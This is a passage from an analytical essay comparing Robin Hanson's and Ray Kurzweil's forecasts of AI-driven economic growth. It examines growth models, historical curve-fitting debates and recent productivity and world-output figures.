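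Hanson avoids this by assuming diminishing returns to all inputs together. In his example the exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 percent. He says he chose this to rule out accelerating growth, and that growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing returns. The paper also includes a variant in which technology improves with experience, which corresponds to his third reason for faster growth. In that variant, moving α̃ from 0.25 to 0.24, which gives machines just 4 percent of labour's contribution, eliminates the steady solution, and growth accelerates without settling down. Hanson kept to the version in which technological progress comes from outside the model because he wanted conservative estimates. That is reasonable for showing that growth could jump tenfold, but it does not support the claim that growth would settle at a new steady rate.

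Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who once shared a blog with Hanson, argued the point further using a model of uploaded researchers. The model assumes that computer speed rises exponentially with y, the time that researchers experience. If the researchers run on those computers, they experience time at the computers' own speed, so dy/dt = e^y, where t is calendar time, and y = −ln(C − t). Computer speed is then 1/(C − t), a hyperbola that becomes infinite at t = C. Yudkowsky expected speed to follow this curve only for as long as computers would otherwise have kept improving exponentially, so it would not actually become infinite. His deeper objection was that Hanson's scenario fills the economy with cheap copies of human minds without anyone ever examining one and improving its design.

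Economists have since made the case in more conventional terms. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), reviewed the arguments over whether AI that substitutes for labour would speed up growth by a factor of ten or more. One argument in favour is that such AI could restore the increasing returns that accelerated growth in the past. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, modelled an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. They found two feedback loops, one through better technology and one through higher output, which pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the loops' combined effect is stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce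 a singularity within six years. Anton Korinek, one of the paper's four authors, now leads research at the AI company Anthropic. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports his warning that full automation of AI research could trigger a growth explosion in three years.

Hanson replies by appealing to experience. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), he accepts that economic models sometimes contain feedback that could run away, but says this rarely happens in practice. In his blog post *Foom Debate, Again*, he argues that anyone forecasting rapid AI growth should start from what economists have learned about growth. But most of that experience comes from industrial economies, which could not manufacture workers. The farming era is a better precedent for Hanson, since more food soon meant more farmers. On his fit, growth in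 that era stayed steady for thousands of years, though the data are mostly guesswork.

Jobs that machines cannot yet do are a stronger limit on growth. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese translation of his article, the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the economy to a chain limited by its weakest links. A job that stays with humans keeps a fixed share of income in Hanson's equation, but with weak links, the remaining human jobs take a rising share as everything else gets cheaper, and they limit total output. Jones thinks this could delay faster growth for decades, and that growth might eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates almost all the weak links. Davidson and colleagues answer that bottlenecks do not change their result if automation advances fast enough. The dispute is therefore largely about how long the last human jobs survive, and there is little evidence on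 that. If many such jobs are slow to automate, they could keep growth steady for a while, but nothing in these models keeps it at one rate for an entire era.

### Trained AI came first

Hanson expected brain emulation to arrive before human-level AI built by ordinary means. He used to ask AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how much of the way to human-level ability it had come in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 percent, with no acceleration, which puts the goal two to four centuries away. That estimate now looks too pessimistic. No human brain has yet been emulated, while trained AI systems are already making software engineers more productive, as Jones notes, and AI companies use them to speed up their own research.

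His reasons have not held up much better. In 2016, Open Philanthropy suggested to him that a few more advances on the scale of deep learning might be enough for human-level AI. Hanson doubted it because he thinks the brain consists of many different modules, so a better version of any one adds little to the whole. Large language models have since improved at writing, programming and mathematics together, through one general training method.

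Hanson was still presenting the em scenario in 2026, when he gave a talk called *The Age of EM* in Puerto Rico for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies. In an earlier workshop talk, *What if Cheap Emulations* (2023), he said the age of ems could begin in the next century, after a transition of less than a decade. He names cheaper and more effective AI of another kind as one thing that could end the em era, so his account allows that the era may never start if such AI arrives first.

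Much of the economic argument would still hold if the machine workers were AIs rather than brain emulations. When Hanson announced his model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), he described it as covering "uploads or AIs", and its equation does not depend on where a machine worker's abilities come from.

| Part of the argument | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Labour is the input whose replacement matters most | Any cheap substitute for labour |
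| Growth jumps about tenfold | A substitute that gets cheaper as fast as computers do |
| Wages collapse and people live on capital | A substitute for nearly all jobs |
| Machines take most jobs almost at once | Machines with a human-like balance of abilities, such as ems |
| Workers respect human property as today's workers respect pensions | Minds with human motives and a stake in the same institutions |
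| Clans of copies and classes based on speed | Ems |

Without ems, the sudden switch is the most doubtful part of Hanson's account. Trained AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so the human advantage varies more between jobs than Hanson expected. In his model with a range of jobs, if that advantage differs by a factor of 100 between the 25th-percentile and 75th-percentile jobs, instead of 3, machines take about ten years rather than four to go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters. Removing ems weakens the argument for human safety even more, because that argument relies on ems having started out as people.

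In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said it is usually best to wait until a problem appears in a substantial form before working on it. Automation by trained AI has now appeared in such a form. In *robots took most jobs insurance*, Hanson suggests splitting funds of shares, bonds and property into two kinds of asset. Workers buy the kind that keeps its value only if machines take most jobs, and investors buy the other. This practical proposal does not depend on ems. One possible trigger he gives is a fall in the share of people in the labour force from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in less than ten years. Under that trigger, the workers' assets would pay nothing if the same fall took fifteen years.

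## Where the two forecasts part and what the evidence says

Hanson has written little about Kurzweil by name. In his growth paper, he cites Kurzweil for trends in computing and for an estimate that desktop computers would match the human brain in the mid-2020s. These citations use Kurzweil's hardware figures but do not address his theory.

Hanson comments on Kurzweil more directly in his blog post *Aaronson on Singularity*, a reply to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Aaronson doubted that the Singularity would arrive before 2045, or even before 2300, partly because progress in transport and energy seemed to have slowed. Hanson agreed that most economists see steady, modest growth, "not the rapid acceleration Kurzweil touts". He added that Kurzweil expects every technology ever hyped to deliver its promise and more within a decade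 or two. But he disagreed with Aaronson's view that there is little worth saying about the subject. He thought brain emulation was likely within about half a century and deserved more attention than global warming.

Hanson makes other arguments that apply to Kurzweil without naming him. In IEEE Spectrum, he describes people who expect human-level AI soon after computers match the brain's performance, and he considers this unlikely to happen soon. Their view is close to Kurzweil's reasoning about hardware. In *Roberts On Robots*, his note on a 2011 EconTalk podcast interview with the economist Russ Roberts, Hanson defends his own scenario and does not mention Kurzweil. The two men have debated little, so most of the comparison has to come from their separate arguments and from the growth figures.

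### From one fast sector to the whole economy

Kurzweil extends the trend in computing to everything else. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade, and that the trends behind productivity were just entering their explosive phase. He calculated that if investors accepted this, share prices would triple and investors would be $40 trillion richer.

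Hanson expects the rest of the economy to slow a fast sector down. In IEEE Spectrum he also argues that most innovation consists of small gains by people who build and use things, so a system with many parts improves more smoothly than any one part, and the world economy has the most parts of all. He cites a data series by the economic historian Angus Maddison, in which world product grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003 despite enormous technical change. Hanson found no short-term acceleration in it that he could attribute to a particular technology.

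Hanson's growth equation helps locate the disagreement. In his example, before machine workers arrive, computers earn 2 percent of income and their prices halve every two years. Falling computer prices supply 0.02 × 0.347/0.48, or about 1.4 percentage points of the economy's 4.3 percent growth. That contribution is large for a small sector, but it stays the same each year. For the whole economy's growth to accelerate, computing would have to earn a growing share of income, or computers would have to improve at a growing rate.

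If Kurzweil's double exponential held, computing would improve at a rising rate, and he would be right to expect faster growth everywhere. But his recent figures show computing per dollar rising at a nearly constant rate. The remaining route to faster growth is for computers to account for a growing share of income, and the obvious way for that share to become much larger is for computers to do the work that people are now paid for. On this point, the evidence brings Kurzweil's forecast closer to Hanson's mechanism.

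Kurzweil replies that economists measure output badly. In 2001 he cited an estimate by the economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils that the quality of existing goods had improved by 1.5 percent a year for 20 years. Official statisticians allowed for only 0.5 percent, so they understated growth by about a percentage point a year, even without counting entirely new products.

By 2024 Kurzweil needed a larger correction. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, quotes his concession that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s. He thinks several trillion dollars of the economy are "missing" because information products are so cheap. The computer he used as a student cost MIT $3.1 million in 1963 and added that much to recorded economic activity. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds only a few hundred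 dollars. He values free services by pricing users' time at the minimum wage, which gives $287 billion for Facebook in the United States in 2020 and more than $1 trillion a year for all social media, which brought in only about $36 billion in advertising.

He is right that output and welfare can grow at different rates. Brynjolfsson (2025), an economist who studies digital goods, points out that GDP measures production. More cars or haircuts raise both production and the benefit to consumers, but wider use of free phone maps can benefit consumers without raising production. *What do GDP growth curves really mean* adds that if statisticians value past output at today's prices, the total consists mostly of things that are still expensive, such as property, while goods that became very cheap hardly count. American statisticians reduce this problem by comparing neighbouring years and chaining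 the results, but a product still counts for less if people spend less on it as its price falls.

However, the correction is too small. A trillion dollars was about 5 percent of American GDP in 2019, so if all of that value had appeared within 15 years, it would have added roughly 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Correcting the quality error would raise annual growth by a percentage point, but growth would accelerate only if the error kept getting bigger, and Kurzweil gives no evidence that it does.

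The reply also changes the original claim. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote about the Federal Reserve's "speed limit" for growth and about share prices, and both depend on things people pay for. FAI makes a similar point about public finances, since governments cannot tax a benefit that nobody buys. It also gives a simpler explanation for the missing growth, which is that each further gain in computing power is worth less to the buyer. Hanson said almost exactly the same about word processing. The economist Philip Trammell thinks statisticians could in principle extend GDP to cover free goods, but he also argues that future GDP growth and future prosperity are less connected than many people realise.

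### One curve or several steps

Hanson's curve-fitting does not settle whether Kurzweil is right about history, because the smooth curve he rejected was a hyperbola, which Kurzweil rejects too.

Kurzweil's double exponential fits world product even worse. If the doubling time was 15 years in 2000 and the growth rate halves with every decade further back, as his ten-year rule requires, world product barely doubles during the whole twentieth century. In De Long's series it rises 37-fold. A rule under which the growth rate changes more slowly fails for earlier periods. Growth became about 60 times as fast between the farming era and the middle of the twentieth century. If that happened smoothly from 1700 to 1950, the growth rate doubled every 42 years, and the same curve allows only about 5 percent growth in all the millennia before 1700. Kurzweil wrote that the second level of growth had been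 too small to notice until the 1990s, but his formula has no long period of steady growth in which it could have gone unnoticed.

The serious smooth rival to Hanson's steps is therefore the hyperbola, which is also the shape of Kurzweil's chart of milestones. David Roodman fitted one to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He gave the equation in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, where y is world product and g its growth rate:

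g = s · y^B

Growth is exponential when B is zero and hyperbolic when B is positive. In the hyperbolic case, output becomes infinite in 1/(B·g) years, where g is the current growth rate. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

Roodman also added random shocks, such as a plague or a burst of invention, whose effects carry forward. In 10,000 simulated futures starting from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman considers infinite output impossible, and he calls the result a paradox because the same model is the best statistical description of the past he has seen.

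The failures of Roodman's model are more useful for the comparison with Hanson. Roodman fitted the model to the data before each date and checked where that date's figure fell among the simulated paths. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were low. Leaving out the shocks, a curve that reaches infinity 28 years after 2019 with B = 0.55 has a growth rate of 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5 percent, in 2019. Actual world product had doubled since 2000, growing about 3.6 percent a year. Growth that jumps and then stays level would produce this pattern, with output above the model's predictions during the jump and below them afterwards.

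Roodman partly accepts this, saying that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". But he has seen no simple equation whose solution produces episodes, and he thinks Hanson stops extrapolating too early. If the next mode doubles output in days or weeks, the one after it could arrive within days and double output in seconds. A series of steps would then also lead to a singularity.

Ben Garfinkel's criticism, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, starts from the quality of the data. He tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1) from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it in several datasets, including archaeological ones, and concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution is at least as consistent with the evidence. Using population figures up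 to 1700, he put the exponent B between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. Roodman rightly objects that the important question is whether B is above zero, whatever its exact value. But the range does not show that B is above zero either, and Garfinkel himself thinks the data are too poor for the result to matter.

Hanson's model centres on steady growth under farming. A calculation by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who answered Garfinkel at length, shows that the case for it depends on a population estimate for AD 1 that could easily be wrong by half. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would mean 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up well before industry. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and output only doubled by 1500, that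 slower rate would mean about hundredfold growth over the earlier period, which is believable.

Christiano also thinks the three-exponential model fits the data after 1500 very badly, and that its extra parameters count against it. Garfinkel answers that a transition need not follow a sum of exponentials, especially when potatoes and maize from the Americas were raising populations at the same time. He finds a break plausible because industrial societies differ from farming ones in their energy sources, education, transport and institutions. Christiano replies that a sudden change is less likely if it has many causes, unless something made them all change together. One candidate comes from the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues, in Garfinkel's summary, that expanding trade raised English wages, and that high wages combined with cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing.

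Garfinkel's best guess is that growth in earlier eras was irregular, with a rough upper limit, rather than a series of steady modes as Hanson proposes. The record of the last three centuries favours a step over a smooth hyperbola, but the older record is too weak to show that growth between the steps was constant.

Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, thinks continuous acceleration is a reasonable but ambiguous fit, and that better data might show a mixture. He argues that the choice between the two models matters less than it seems, because Hanson's modes also imply a dramatic acceleration this century or not far into the next. That is fair for long-range planning, but less so for what people should see before the acceleration. On Roodman's curve, growth should already be rising with each doubling of output, while on Hanson's account the economy can look ordinary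 until a few years before the jump.

### Growth since 2000

In *Kurzweilomics*, Kling (2005) turned Kurzweil's theory into a forecast that economists could check. If the pace of innovation doubles every decade and innovation drives productivity, he reasoned, productivity growth should double every decade too. American productivity growth would rise from 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005 to 7 percent in the decade to 2015 and 14 percent in the decade to 2025. Average income would rise from $35,000 to more than $250,000. Kling compared this with Hanson's doubling time of two weeks, which he found even more striking.

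Kling inferred these figures, but the inference is fair because in 2001 Kurzweil had made the same claim about the economy's growth rate. The starting point was generous. In *Productivity Growth in the 2000s* (2003), DeLong, the economic historian whose world product series Hanson used, put American productivity growth at 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2002. From that base, the forecasts would be 5.6 and 11.2 percent.

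Hanson's preferred fit, the CES combination, also implied faster growth. In it, world growth rises from 5.1 percent a year in 2000 to 5.8 percent in 2025, on the way to 11.6 percent, a rate that doubles the world economy every 6.3 years.

| Forecast | Predicted growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, from Kurzweil's 2001 essay | At least 3.5% a year from about 2002 | Above 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, in the years to 2024 |
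| US productivity, in Kling's reading of Kurzweil | 14% a year in the decade to 2025 | 2.1% from 2024 to 2025 |
| World product, on Hanson's CES curve | 5.8% in 2025 | 3.4% in 2025 |

The first outcome comes from FAI, which attributes the two good years to the housing bubble and the recovery from the pandemic. The second is the official figure in FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026) puts productivity growth over the current business cycle at 2.2 percent a year. Even at that rate, productivity would rise 55 percent in twenty years, while Kling's figures imply a sevenfold rise. Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's estimate of world economic growth in 2025. By July, the fund expected growth of 3.0 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, according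 to the Australian Industry Group (2026).

Kurzweil could point to recent growth in American productivity, though so far it has only returned to the pace of two earlier booms. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculates that productivity has grown by 2.7 percent a year since the beginning of 2023, well above its trend. On DeLong's figures, it grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 and again from 1995 to 2002. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to American growth since late 2020. Under that model, a quarter with growth of 5 percent at an annual rate would still be within the normal range, but one of 10 percent would not.

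AI's economic effect is now large enough to appear in world forecasts. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) reports that AI-driven demand is helping countries in the global technology supply chain, while war is hurting energy importers. But demand for chips and data centres is not the same as higher output per worker, and the IMF expects the advanced economies to grow by only 1.7 percent in 2026. Kurzweil could still answer that the steep part of the curve lies ahead, although he said in 2001 that it had already begun.

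Hanson's CES curve also overestimated growth, but by less. It implied a doubling time of about 12 years for 2025, whereas the world economy doubles in about 21 years at 3.4 percent annual growth and 23 years at 3.0 percent. Part of the gap comes from De Long's allowance for new goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to the series Hanson fitted. With that allowance, growth in 2025 was about 4.1 percent and the doubling time 17 years. This is close to the 15 years in Hanson's simpler four-term model, but there is no sign that the doubling time is falling towards 6.3 years.

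Hanson can account for ordinary growth better than Kurzweil can, because he mainly forecasts a jump and expects ordinary growth before it. Such growth is consistent with the idea of a jump, but not with the numbers he attached to it. With a starting doubling time of 21 years instead of 6.3, the same past speed-ups give a next doubling time of one to two months rather than about two weeks. The six further doublings that he expected to end by 2075 would take until about 2134.

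Hanson later loosened his forecast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that the transition will probably come "sometime in the next few centuries" and last about a decade, and that the economy may then double every few months or faster. This is easier to reconcile with the record than his earlier forecast that the economy would be doubling every two weeks within a century. He still gives the current doubling time as fifteen years, although the last full doubling, from 2000 to 2019, took nineteen.
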